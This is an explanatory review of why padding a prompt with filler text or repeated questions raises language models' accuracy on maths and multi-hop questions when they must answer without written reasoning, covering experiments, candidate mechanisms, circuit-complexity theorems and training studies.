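# Why padding a prompt raises language models' scores on maths and multi-hop questions

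## What prompt padding is and how its gains might be explained

Prompt padding is extra text in a language model's prompt that gives no new information about the question. It can be filler, which is meaningless text that is identical for every question, such as a row of dots, a count from 1 to 300 or a passage of lorem ipsum. It can also be question repeats, which are further copies of the question. Filler began as a check on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the written reasoning with strings of "..." to test whether chain of thought helps merely because a longer text gives the model more computation. The replacement brought no benefit. Many later models do benefit from padding, and researchers disagree about why.

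In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition maths problems, requiring an immediate answer with no written reasoning. The model solved 45.2% of the problems without padding and 51.0% when a count from 1 to 300 followed each one. The uplift, meaning accuracy with padding minus accuracy without it on the same questions, was 5.8 percentage points, a net gain of about 53 problems. Stating each problem five times instead raised accuracy about as much, to 51.2%.

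In simplified form, and with a made-up problem, the unpadded prompt looks like this:

```
Reply with the number only.
Problem: What is 17 × 24 − 39?
Answer:
```

The padded prompt has one more line:

```
Reply with the number only.
Problem: What is 17 × 24 − 39?
Filler: 1 2 3 4 5 ... 300
Answer:
```

Greenblatt's real prompts also contained ten solved examples before the question, each answered with only a number. These are called few-shot examples, and a prompt with ten of them is "10-shot". The closing "Answer:" is an answer prefill, which means that Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply so that the model could not reason in writing first.

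### How a model could use meaningless text

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own position. Every position passes through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector for each position, a list of numbers called the hidden state. In the open model DeepSeek V3, the hidden state at each of the 60 layers has about 7,000 numbers per position (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026, *Reading Between the Dots*).

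Positions exchange information through attention. At each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. It compares a position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. The output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values and d is the number of entries in a key. A mask blocks later positions, so information flows only forward through the text. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and the model uses the top-layer vector at the last position to produce the next token. The software stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a KV cache for later tokens to use.

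Filler enlarges this store. If a prompt gains M tokens, the model computes M more vectors at every layer. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) calls this an expanded computation space. A count from 1 to 100, for example, adds roughly 200 tokens in the models that Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*.

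The model can use that space to work on the question only if the filler follows the question. Each filler position can then attend to the question, and its vectors may come to hold a partial result, such as the product 17 × 24, which the answer position can attend to. When filler precedes the question, its positions cannot attend to later text, so its vectors are the same whatever the question is and cannot hold any work on it. They can still alter how the model processes the question, because the question's tokens attend to them.

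Padding adds positions but no layers. Later positions can use a result from layer 10 only from layer 11 upward, so the longest chain of dependent steps cannot exceed the number of layers, however many dots the prompt contains. Sachan (2023), in *llms are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, describes this as a circuit that grows in size while its depth stays capped. Chain of thought avoids this limit because the model picks each written token from the output of its top layer and then feeds that token back in at the bottom. Filler tokens are fixed in advance, so they cannot carry results back to the bottom layer.

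Filler may still help on problems that look sequential to a person. A commenter on *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, a post that sets out the depth limit, pointed out that a step too large for three layers at a single position may fit into three layers when the work is spread across many positions.

### Five candidate explanations

The explanation that attracts most interest is question-specific computation, in which the model uses the padding positions for work that depends on the question, then draws on the results to answer. For example, a multi-hop question requires chaining two or more facts, as in "Who won a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium?" The model might work out the atomic number, 43, in early layers at the padding positions, which would leave more layers for finding the 1943 winner.

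A second candidate is a general change in the model's internal state, which would be much the same for any question. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, give a concrete mechanism for filler that stands before the question. Attention weights sum to one, so filler takes a share of them and shrinks the weights on the original tokens by some factor λ. Repeated tokens also have nearly identical values, so together they add roughly the same vector everywhere. The result is approximately

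new attention output = λ × old attention output + a shift.

Shi and colleagues argue that this rescaling moves activations in the first layer's feed-forward network away from zero and so strengthens weak signals. If so, the model need not work on the question at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues, who place filler after the question, allow for a similar explanation. They note that inserting tokens changes positions and attention patterns, and they do not attribute the gain to extra computation alone.

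Format and cue effects could also raise scores without the model doing useful work at the filler positions. In the padded prompts, Greenblatt told the model about the filler and described it as extra space to process the problem. A commenter objected that this wording might simply signal that a correct answer matters, as other small prompt changes do. Few-shot examples can act as cues too, because in several experiments they contain the same filler as the test question. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem with models whose written reasoning can be switched on or off. Such a model may do better in the "on" mode merely because its training favoured that mode. To control for this "ON/OFF bias", they kept the model in the "on" mode and replaced its reasoning with either a single "Let me think." or many repetitions of the phrase. Only the amount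 of text differed, and the longer version did better.

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data, could explain the uplift only if padding makes memorised answers easier to retrieve. Otherwise, a memorised answer should raise accuracy equally with and without padding, leaving the difference between the two scores unchanged. It is quite possible that padding does help retrieval. In the same experiments, padding the prompt with repetitions of "Let me think." raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a set of hard factual questions, most of which require recalling one fact.

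Scoring faults can also create an uplift only if they affect padded and unpadded runs unequally. Padding may lead a model to reason in writing after all, and the provider's interface may not return that text. A researcher may discard responses that contain reasoning, which creates a selection effect if those responses come mostly from hard problems, because the remaining problems are easier. The unpadded prompt may also produce more answers that have the right number in the wrong format, which a grading program marks wrong.

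| Explanation | The uplift should disappear when | The uplift should remain when |
|---|---|---|
| Question-specific computation | filler stands before the question, or cannot attend to it | the wording changes, or the problems are new |
| General change of internal state | an intervention cancels the change | filler cannot attend to the question |
| Format and cue effects | the unpadded prompt supplies the same cue or an equally familiar format | the cue stays and the filler goes |
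| Contamination | the problems are newer than the training data | the problems and answers have long been public |
| Scoring faults | every response counts and the model has no chance to reason in writing | the same fault affects the new test |

Several of these explanations can hold at once, even within a single prompt. In one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler still raised scores after they had cut it off from all earlier text, so the filler could not have been doing computation specific to the question. Brauer and colleagues changed DeepSeek V3's answers by copying filler states from one question to another, which would not be expected if filler only changed the model's state in a general way. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the gains may not have the same cause.

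### Padding can make a prompt stranger or more natural

A broader form of the cue explanation concerns distribution shift, a difference between the prompts in a test and the text in a model's training data. Such a shift can raise or lower a score.

Padding can lower scores by making the prompt unusual, since long runs of dots or spaces are rare in training text. Jang and colleagues added up to 8,192 filler tokens to multiple-choice questions and found that beyond 1,024 tokens accuracy fell to the 20% range in almost all cases, about what guessing among four options would give. Filler might therefore support useful computation and still lower the score, if the harm from the unusual prompt outweighs the benefit. Likewise, an unchanged score does not prove that the filler positions contributed nothing, because the two effects could cancel out.

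The *unpadded* prompt may instead be the unnatural one. Many current models learn to write at length before they answer a hard question, and an immediate-answer test removes that text. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, had to force immediate answers from Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model whose reasoning cannot be turned off, and warned that the set-up might hurt performance by being "very out-of-distribution". Padding puts some text back between question and answer. If that alone makes the prompt more familiar to the model, the gain comes from reversing a drop in performance that the test itself caused.

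One of Greenblatt's results fits this reading. On questions that ask for the sum of two facts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% without few-shot examples or repeats. Stating the question five times raised the score to 84.7%, and adding ten solved examples as well raised it only to 85.7%. Repeats seem able to replace examples, which mainly show the model what kind of answer to give. Greenblatt does not know why this happens, and the reason could also be that the model processes the question a second time.

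Padding might even help by making a prompt less familiar. Sachan found that filler raised GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, by about 10 points, but didn't improve the scores of GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. A commenter suggested that strange text makes GPT-4 depart from behaviours it learned in fine-tuning on human feedback, some of which may harm its maths.

Given these possibilities, finding that filler helps after the question but not before it would not settle whether the model uses the filler for question-specific computation. The result would also fit the theory that a model only needs a gap, whatever it contains, between a question and its answer.

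### What counts as real reasoning

The question of whether a model "really reasons" over dots can be tested in part by checking whether question-specific computation takes place and whether it produces the uplift. Brauer and colleagues have a test for the first. They take two questions that share a number but differ in a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93 and the age at which someone else died plus 93. They run both, then copy the keys and values at the filler positions from one run into the other. If the answer moves towards the copied question's answer, the filler positions held information about that question and the answer depended on that information.

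The second half requires more evidence. In a discussion of such swaps, Sachan noted that a model could copy the details of a problem into the filler positions and solve it there, doing no more work than it would have done without them. A swap would then spoil the answer even though the filler had added nothing. To attribute the uplift to question-specific computation, an experimenter must also show that accuracy falls back to the unpadded level when the model cannot do that computation in the filler positions.

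This definition allows any method. A crude rule of thumb qualifies if the model applies it at the filler positions and the result feeds into the answer. Retrieving a memorised solution qualifies on the same terms, so the same correct answer can involve both contamination and question-specific computation. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used a stricter standard. They trained models on invented facts, so that neither memorised answers nor shortcuts could explain success at combining them. The definition excludes improvements in what the model does at the question's own tokens, however useful, and it has no bearing on whether a model understands anything or has experiences.

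### A new ability or a better-elicited one

A higher score can mean that a model now solves problems it couldn't solve before, or that it more often solves problems it could already solve some of the time. Gekhman and colleagues separate the two with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If padding raises accuracy on single answers but leaves pass@100 unchanged, the model is more often solving problems it could already solve. If pass@100 also rises, the model is producing correct answers that it had not produced in a hundred attempts without padding.

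One question in Greenblatt's multi-hop tests asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% of the time with it. Filler made the model far more reliable on a question it could already sometimes answer.

Written reasoning shows a similar pattern for facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), it recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not state directly, compared with less than 20% of those they had not stored. We can't tell from the average accuracy in the opening case which kind of gain Claude Opus 4.5 made on its competition problems. Better elicitation would not be evidence against question-specific computation either, because a model that gets a sum right four times in five instead of one in five may well be doing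 more computation on it each time.

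## What extra positions can compute in theory and in purpose-trained models

Question-specific computation can explain the uplift only if a transformer, the type of network these language models use, can do useful work at positions that contain only dots. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they require, shows that idealised transformers can. It does not show whether training produces models that use this ability, so several research groups have tested this by training models on filler.

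### Steps in sequence and work side by side

Theorists usually compare a transformer with a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates in which bits flow in one direction. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of steps that must run in sequence, since gates on the same level can run at the same time. A transformer's layers give it depth and its positions give it width, so padding makes it wider without making it deeper.

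The complexity classes below group problems by the circuits that can solve them as the input length n grows. In each, the number of gates can grow at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n.

| Class | Depth of the circuits | Gates | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | fixed | AND, OR, NOT | adding two binary numbers |
| TC⁰ | fixed | also majority votes | parity: does a string contain an odd number of 1s? |
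| TC¹ | grows like log n | as in TC⁰ | connectivity: does a path join two points of a network? |
| NC | grows like any fixed power of log n | as in TC⁰ | every problem in TC¹, TC² and so on |
| P | no separate limit | as in TC⁰ | working out the output of any given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. Parity is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰, so TC⁰ is strictly larger. Most theorists expect TC⁰ to be smaller than P, but no one has proved it.

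A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that filler does not let it solve problems outside this class. If filler lengthens a prompt from n tokens to n², and the circuit that simulates the transformer grows with the cube of the input length, the padded circuit has about n⁶ gates. Its size is still polynomial, and its depth is unchanged.

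Some problems therefore stay out of reach no matter how many dots the prompt contains. One example is tracking a ball under one of five cups through a list of shuffles. Merging neighbouring shuffles in pairs halves the list each round, so 1,000 shuffles take about 10 rounds and a million take about 20. Filler lets the model do the merges within a round in parallel, but the rounds must still happen in sequence, and a model with a fixed number of layers cannot complete enough of them once the list is long enough. This limit assumes that no cleverer method exists, which is a conjecture. With chain of thought, the model can instead write down the ball's position after each shuffle. Transformers that can write out reasoning of polynomial length can solve every problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

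### A worked example: three numbers that sum to zero

The problem called 3SUM asks whether a list contains three numbers that sum to zero. Pfau and colleagues use a version with arithmetic modulo 10, in which only the last digit of a sum counts. Take the list 2, 7, 3, 1, which has six pairs, and put six dots after it. A transformer can solve the problem in three rounds:

1. Each dot's position attends to one pair of numbers and adds them.
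2. Each dot's position searches the list for a third number that would bring its sum to zero.
3. The answer position attends to all six dots and outputs "True" if any of them found a match.

| Dot | Pair | Sum modulo 10 | Number needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 7 | 9 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 5 | 5 | no |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 3 | 7 | yes |
| 4 | 7, 3 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 5 | 7, 1 | 8 | 2 | yes |
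| 6 | 3, 1 | 4 | 6 | no |

The answer is "True", because 2 + 7 + 1 = 10. A list of 100 numbers would need 4,950 dots to cover its pairs, but still only three rounds. The dots are identical, so the pair each one handles can depend only on its position, and the model has to learn which position handles which pair.

Without the dots, the model can compute only at the list's own positions. One attention layer compares positions in pairs, making about n² comparisons, but the number of triples grows with n³. This is the intuitive reason to expect an unpadded transformer to fail on long lists, though it isn't a proof.

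Pfau and colleagues generalise the example through logic. 3SUM is the statement

∃i ∃j ∃k: xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10), with i, j and k distinct.

Each ∃ ("there exists") is a quantifier, and this statement nests three of them. Pfau and colleagues propose that filler helps with problems that nest more than two. For k nested quantifiers, nᵏ filler tokens are enough, because each token can handle one combination of values. A problem may need fewer. For 3SUM, about n²/2 tokens are enough, rather than n³.

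### What the theorems establish

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, extended this idea to every problem in TC⁰. They use the fact that a logical formula can express any such problem if it may also use a quantifier meaning "for most". For a formula with k variables and an input of length n, they append nᵏ padding tokens, one for each way of assigning input positions to the variables. The transformer then evaluates the formula from the inside out, using one layer per level of nesting.

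To check whether "there exists an i such that P" is true, for instance, a padding position attends equally to the n padding positions that match it on every variable except i. The average of their truth values is c/n, where c is the number of values of i that make P true. The statement is true if this average is greater than 1/(2n). A transformer of fixed depth with polynomial padding can therefore solve every problem in TC⁰, but it can't solve any problem outside TC⁰.

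Solving harder problems takes more depth, which Merrill and Sabharwal add by looping, or running the same block of layers repeatedly. With polynomial padding and about (log n)ᵈ loops, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, whose circuits have depth (log n)ᵈ.

These results do not show that the padding was necessary, because unpadded transformers might solve the same problems. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that some problems do require padding when a transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Such a transformer can solve every problem in AC⁰ with polynomially many pause tokens (the paper's term for filler), but only some of them without any. This is because a circuit whose size grows as some fixed power of the input length n can simulate the unpadded transformer, and AC⁰ contains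 problems that need larger circuits.

That proof allows the designer to build an unrelated model for each input length. If one simple procedure must generate the models for all lengths, London and Kanade can prove a gap only between transformers of the same depth, and only with more than polynomially many pause tokens. For transformers whose numerical precision grows with log n, they show that padded models can compute everything in TC⁰, but they cannot show that unpadded models compute less. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, still state that unpadded models compute less only as a conjecture. London and Kanade do prove that, for any number of layers, some deeper transformer solves problems that no transformer with that many layers can solve using polynomially many pauses.

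Merrill and Sabharwal's proof uses an idealised form of attention, in which a position attends only to its highest-scoring matches. Svete and colleagues show that the softmax attention of real models gives the same classes, so the results do not depend on this idealisation.

The amount of padding is a bigger obstacle to applying the theory. For a question of 100 tokens and a formula with three variables, the general construction uses a million padding tokens, while a count to 300 supplies a few hundred. London and Kanade note that useful padding may have to outnumber the input by orders of magnitude. According to Svete and colleagues, existing constructions do not establish the smallest amount that a given problem needs. The theorems therefore do not predict that a count to 300 should help Claude Opus 4.5 with a competition problem, but they don't rule it out either, since many calculations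 have a parallel part that needs little padding. For example, multiplying two four-digit numbers involves only 16 products of single digits, which a model could compute in parallel before adding them.

### Small models need detailed supervision to use filler

Pfau and colleagues tested the theory by training a small Llama model, with 34 million parameters and four layers, from random weights on 10 million 3SUM problems. Each list entry had several digits (three in the main experiment), and a triple had to sum to zero in every digit. With six entries, the model learned the task with or without filler. With twelve, it scored 100% with filler and 66% without, which is close to guessing. The unpadded model did worse even though it made five times as many passes through the data during training.

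To check that the dots' positions contributed to the computation, the researchers froze the trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the original number. On an easier version that a model could solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score, so the model relied on the filler positions only when the problem was hard.

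It is less clear that the unpadded model failed because it lacked capacity. Pfau and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a transformer with 10 million parameters could solve 3SUM for lists of up to 10,000 entries in a single pass. They consider this unrealistically generous because it ignores whether training would find such a solution. But if the unpadded model failed at twelve entries because training did not find a solution, then filler made one easier to learn, and the experiment does not rule out an unpadded solution.

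Filler helped only with the right training data. In half of the training sequences, a written solution replaced the dots and listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order. Each sum was independent of the others, so the model could also use this method across a row of dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained the model on filler sequences alone, its accuracy on lists of 14 entries stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. When they used written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning, the model failed to use filler in eight of nine runs.

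In another of their tasks, the model had to count the pairs in a list that sum to zero, but the prompt disguised the list by shifting its digits and revealed the shift only at the end. The model therefore could not decode the list as it first read it. When the prompt repeated the disguised list after revealing the shift, with dots in between, the best of five runs scored 93.6%, against 78.7% with no repeat and 95.1% when the model wrote out the decoded list. Repeating a question may similarly help by letting the model process the start of the question after it has seen the end.

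London and Kanade had the same difficulty with parity. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of 20 to 300 bits, and when the models learned from only the final answer, none beat chance at any length. They therefore added hints during training by having the model also predict, at the j-th pause token, whether the string contained at least j ones. With these hints, the model with pauses did well on strings far longer than those on which the model without pauses failed. The model without pauses was at chance by 100 bits.

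The comparison is slightly uneven because the model without pauses received different hints: the parity of the string so far. A third model provides a fairer comparison. It received the same hints as the model with pauses, and it had no causal mask, so early positions could attend to later ones. It was nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and the model with pauses did even better. Much of the benefit of pauses may therefore come from having positions that can attend to the whole input, with some further gain from the extra workspace.

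### Pauses in pretraining and in fine-tuning

Ordinary text has no labels for what a model should compute at a dot. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can still learn to use pauses if they appear early enough in its training. They trained models with 1 billion and 130 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. In one version, they inserted copies of a special pause token at random places, equal in number to 10% of the sequence length, and did not train the model to predict them. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on particular tasks) with either no pauses or 10 or 50 pauses between question and answer.

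With pauses in both stages, the larger model beat the standard one on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, where the model must find an answer in a passage, and by 8 points on a common-sense test. Its score on GSM8K's maths word problems rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. With pauses in fine-tuning alone, scores improved on about five tasks, by smaller amounts, and fell on GSM8K.

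Goyal and colleagues also pretrained a model with pauses and then left them out afterwards. It clearly beat the standard model on only two tasks, so most of the gain came from having the pauses present when the model answered, not from better pretraining. Reporting the better of the 10-pause and 50-pause results favours the pause models, but two other details count against them. The researchers tuned the training settings for the standard model, and the pauses took up space that would otherwise have held real text.

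These results suggest that a model can learn to use filler without step-by-step hints, but that fine-tuning is a late stage to start. The models were small, and their largest improvements were not in maths.

### Meaningless reasoning that the model writes itself

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied chain of thought by training models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models learned from solutions only. Others learned to write a trace first, a record of the steps that a standard search algorithm takes to solve the maze. For another group, the researchers shuffled the traces so that each maze came with the trace of a different one.

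On new mazes of the same type, models trained on solutions only scored 10.0%, those trained with correct traces scored 79.9%, and those trained with swapped traces scored 83.3%. On one type of cave-like maze absent from training, a model trained with swapped traces scored 95.4%, compared with 62.1% for the model trained with correct traces. Long intermediate text can evidently help a lot even when its content is unrelated to the problem.

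These traces differ from a row of dots because the model writes them itself at test time, so they can carry information in a way that fixed filler cannot. The experiment also does not show what the intermediate tokens do. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that a model may use them to bring an unfamiliar problem closer to its training distribution. In that case, the benefit would come more from reducing distribution shift than from added computation.

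Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, show how much training it can take to make empty tokens useful. They add new, initially meaningless tokens to a model's vocabulary. At first the new tokens can attend to a written chain of thought, but the answer can attend only to the question and the new tokens, so useful information from the reasoning has to pass through them. Later stages remove the written reasoning and reward good answers. The resulting models roughly match ordinary chain of thought with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. Here too the model chooses the tokens, so their sequence varies with the question.

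### Attempts to train a filler benefit into a large model

Baherwani and colleagues ran the closest test of ordinary filler in a large model. They tried to strengthen its effect in Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model wrote filler of its own choosing before answering each four-digit multiplication problem, and only the answer earned a reward.

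Training made the model much better at multiplying, raising its unpadded accuracy from 42.0% to 66.5% when the prompt contained no examples, but it did not make the model better at using filler. On 10,000 problems, the trained model scored 73.62% with random numbers as filler and 73.19% without filler, a difference well within chance. That test covered only one type of filler. In a comparison of 17 types, counting still added 2.0 points after training, but the best of that many types could easily show a gain of that size by luck. Words from the NATO alphabet, which the model came to favour during training, raised its score by 2.9 points before training and lowered it by 1.7 points afterwards.

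Baherwani and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on filler and answers from Claude Opus 4.5, which does gain from filler. They varied the type of filler, the part of the output that Qwen had to imitate and the problems. Accuracy improved in each case, but it improved just as much without filler. A count from 1 to 100 looks the same whatever Claude computes while producing it, so a model that imitates the count learns nothing about that computation.

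These failures fit the experiments with small models, in which the final answer alone was too weak a signal to teach computation over dots. They also make it harder to explain why several commercial models gain from filler without any known training to use it. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues expected large models to start using filler if natural text contained enough parallel problems and enough reasoning in parallel form. London and Kanade doubted that it did, since most written reasoning proceeds one step at a time. The commercial models' gains could mean that large-scale pretraining provides the supervision that final answers alone did not. They could equally arise in a model that never learned to compute over dots, if padding makes the prompt more familiar or acts as a cue. The theorems and the purpose-trained models show that question-specific computation over filler is possible, but telling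 these explanations apart takes experiments on models with no known training to use it.

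## Score gains when models must answer at once

Early tests on models not trained to use filler typically found no benefit, as Lanham and colleagues reported in 2023. Sachan found none in the GPT-3 family either. GPT-4 gained only on school word problems. Filler did not raise its score on quadratic sequences, and its results on addition and greatest common divisors were too noisy to show a trend.

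Those null results held up two years later, when Greenblatt gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same competition problems as Claude Opus 4.5. Filler changed their scores by only 0.3 points, down for one and up for the other. The gains in later models therefore come from a change in the models rather than a better prompt. The earliest model to gain measurably was Claude Opus 3, from 2024, which rose from 19.2% to 21.9% when the prompt stated each problem five times.

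### Competition problems and generated arithmetic

Greenblatt built two datasets. One holds the 907 competition problems, of which about 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, a contest for American middle schools, and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. One problem asks how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. When the prompt stated the problem five times, Claude Opus 4.5 immediately gave the correct answer, 105 (7 × 5 × 3 × 1), but it failed on another problem that asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. The model solved 90.6% of the set when it could reason in writing, so faulty problems and wrong answer keys can explain only a small part of its failures when it had to answer at once.

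The other dataset contains 3,000 computer-generated expressions, though some experiments used only 600 of them. Each has five to seven operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99. A typical one is `(77 - -56) - (-65 - (((-35 * 23) // 30) * -68))`, where `//` means division rounded down.

Greenblatt first tried many amounts of padding on Anthropic's models, then tested other companies' models with the amounts that had worked best. Accuracy in per cent for ten of the models was:

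| Model | Maths, no padding | Maths, count to 300 | Maths, stated 5 times | Arithmetic, no padding | Arithmetic, count to 100 | Arithmetic, stated 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1 | 38.0 | 39.4 | 36.8 | 42.5 | 42.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 25.6 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 13.0 |
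| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 22.4 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |

Each model answers the same problems with and without padding, which makes the larger gains very hard to attribute to chance. Greenblatt used a paired test, which depends on the problems where padding changes whether the answer is right. If filler had no effect on Claude Opus 4.5, a gain as large as the observed 5.8 points would occur about four times in ten million. That probability implies that filler turned roughly 80 wrong answers into right ones and roughly 30 right answers into wrong ones. An unpaired comparison of the two percentages would give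 a probability of about one in a hundred.

The smaller gains are less certain. Greenblatt compared 17 models with and without filler on each dataset, so about one per dataset should pass the usual 5% significance test even if filler had no effect. On the competition problems, DeepSeek V3 (up 2.2 points) and GPT-5.2 (up 2.1) only just pass it. Unpadded scores also vary slightly between runs. On the same problems, Gemini 3 Pro's unpadded score was 47.1% in the runs testing repeats, a point higher than in the runs testing filler.

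Padding barely changes several models' scores. Claude Haiku 4.5's score never changes by more than 1.1 points, and the older Haiku models gain at most 2. GPT-4.1 gains about 2 points from repeats on the competition problems and loses about as much on arithmetic.

The oddest result is that filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's score on generated arithmetic from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%. The same filler raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 13.6 points. The drop may have little to do with the model's arithmetic ability. In later tests, Greenblatt marked any Gemini response that contained reasoning as wrong, and some amounts of padding made such responses much more common.

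### How the gain changes with length

More filler helps up to a point. In Greenblatt's longer sweeps, the uplift in percentage points was:

| Filler counts up to | Opus 4.5, maths | Opus 4, maths | Opus 4.5, arithmetic | GPT-4.1, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +3.8 | +4.1 | +9.7 | +0.2 |
| 100 | +5.3 | +6.1 | +11.9 | −1.5 |
| 300 | +5.8 | +7.0 | +10.7 | −1.3 |
| 1,000 | +6.3 | +4.2 | +8.7 | −4.8 |
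| 3,000 | +5.0 | +3.6 | not tested | not tested |

Repeating the problem produces a similar curve, but the gains hold up better at high counts. On generated arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46.2% with the problem stated once, 55.1% with it stated twice and 59.9% with it stated five times. Its score stayed within a point of that level up to 40 statements.

A count to 30 gives well over half of the largest gain, but not all of it. If padding helped only by separating the question from the answer, a count to 30 should help as much as a count to 300. The gradual rise fits two other explanations, and the curve alone can't distinguish between them. If the model uses the padding for question-specific computation, more positions give it more room, and the gain would level off when the problem has no more work to spread across them. In the attention explanation from Shi and colleagues, each extra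 filler token takes a further share of the attention weights.

The decline at great lengths would make sense if an unusual prompt does more harm as it gets longer. That harm may appear by itself in GPT-4.1's scores, which get no benefit and fall 4.8 points by a count of 1,000.

### GPT-6 Astra

Published results on filler extend to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks with filler counts from 10 to 1,000, but credits ran out before the longest settings were finished on two of them. The interface reported no hidden reasoning on any of the 71,000 responses.

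Without padding, Astra solved 77.1% of a set of competition maths problems that the researchers label "ryan_math" and that is apparently Greenblatt's. Adding a count to 10 raised the score by 2.1 points, a count to 50 by 6.5, to 100 by 9.5, to 500 by 12.4 and to 1,000 by 11.6. The count to 500 closed more than half of the gap between Astra's unpadded score and 100%, while a count to 300 closed about a tenth of the gap for Claude Opus 4.5.

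Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Astra scored 99% or more without filler on three of the nine benchmarks, including a lookup task with up to ten hops, which left almost no room for a gain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose by 3.7 points from 89.4% when the filler was a count to 500. On a benchmark called Hash, it rose by 4.5 points from 20.4% with a count to 1,000.

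Accuracy fell on only one benchmark, a set of 106 numerical questions from a test about strategic scheming. Adding a count to 10 lowered accuracy by 14.2 points from 92.5%, while a count to 500 lowered it by only 3.8 points. Since the shortest filler caused the largest drop, the filler's length can't be the cause. The padded prompts also included an extra instruction sentence telling the model about the filler, which is a plausible cause.

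### A threshold for using repeats

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing models, because a rise from 20% to 25% may involve much easier problems than a rise from 45% to 50%. Greenblatt therefore converted the scores into time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. A model's horizon is the solving time at which it gets half of the problems right. Repeats lengthen the horizon by roughly the same factor, about 1.3, for all the models that benefit from them, so a three-minute horizon would become about four minutes.

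Greenblatt infers from this pattern that models can't use repeats until they reach a fairly sharp capability threshold, after which they get a roughly constant boost. The ability to use filler seems to grow more smoothly and level off at the same boost. This would explain why filler and repeats help the strongest Claude models about equally, while weaker ones gain more from repeats than from filler.

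Accuracy without padding doesn't separate the models that gain from padding from those that don't. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5.1 both solved 20.9% of the competition problems without padding. When each problem was stated five times, Sonnet rose to 26.1%, while GPT-5.1 scored 20.3%. Most of the clear gains in these data came from Anthropic and Google models, so whether a model benefits could depend as much on how its developer trains it as on how capable it is.

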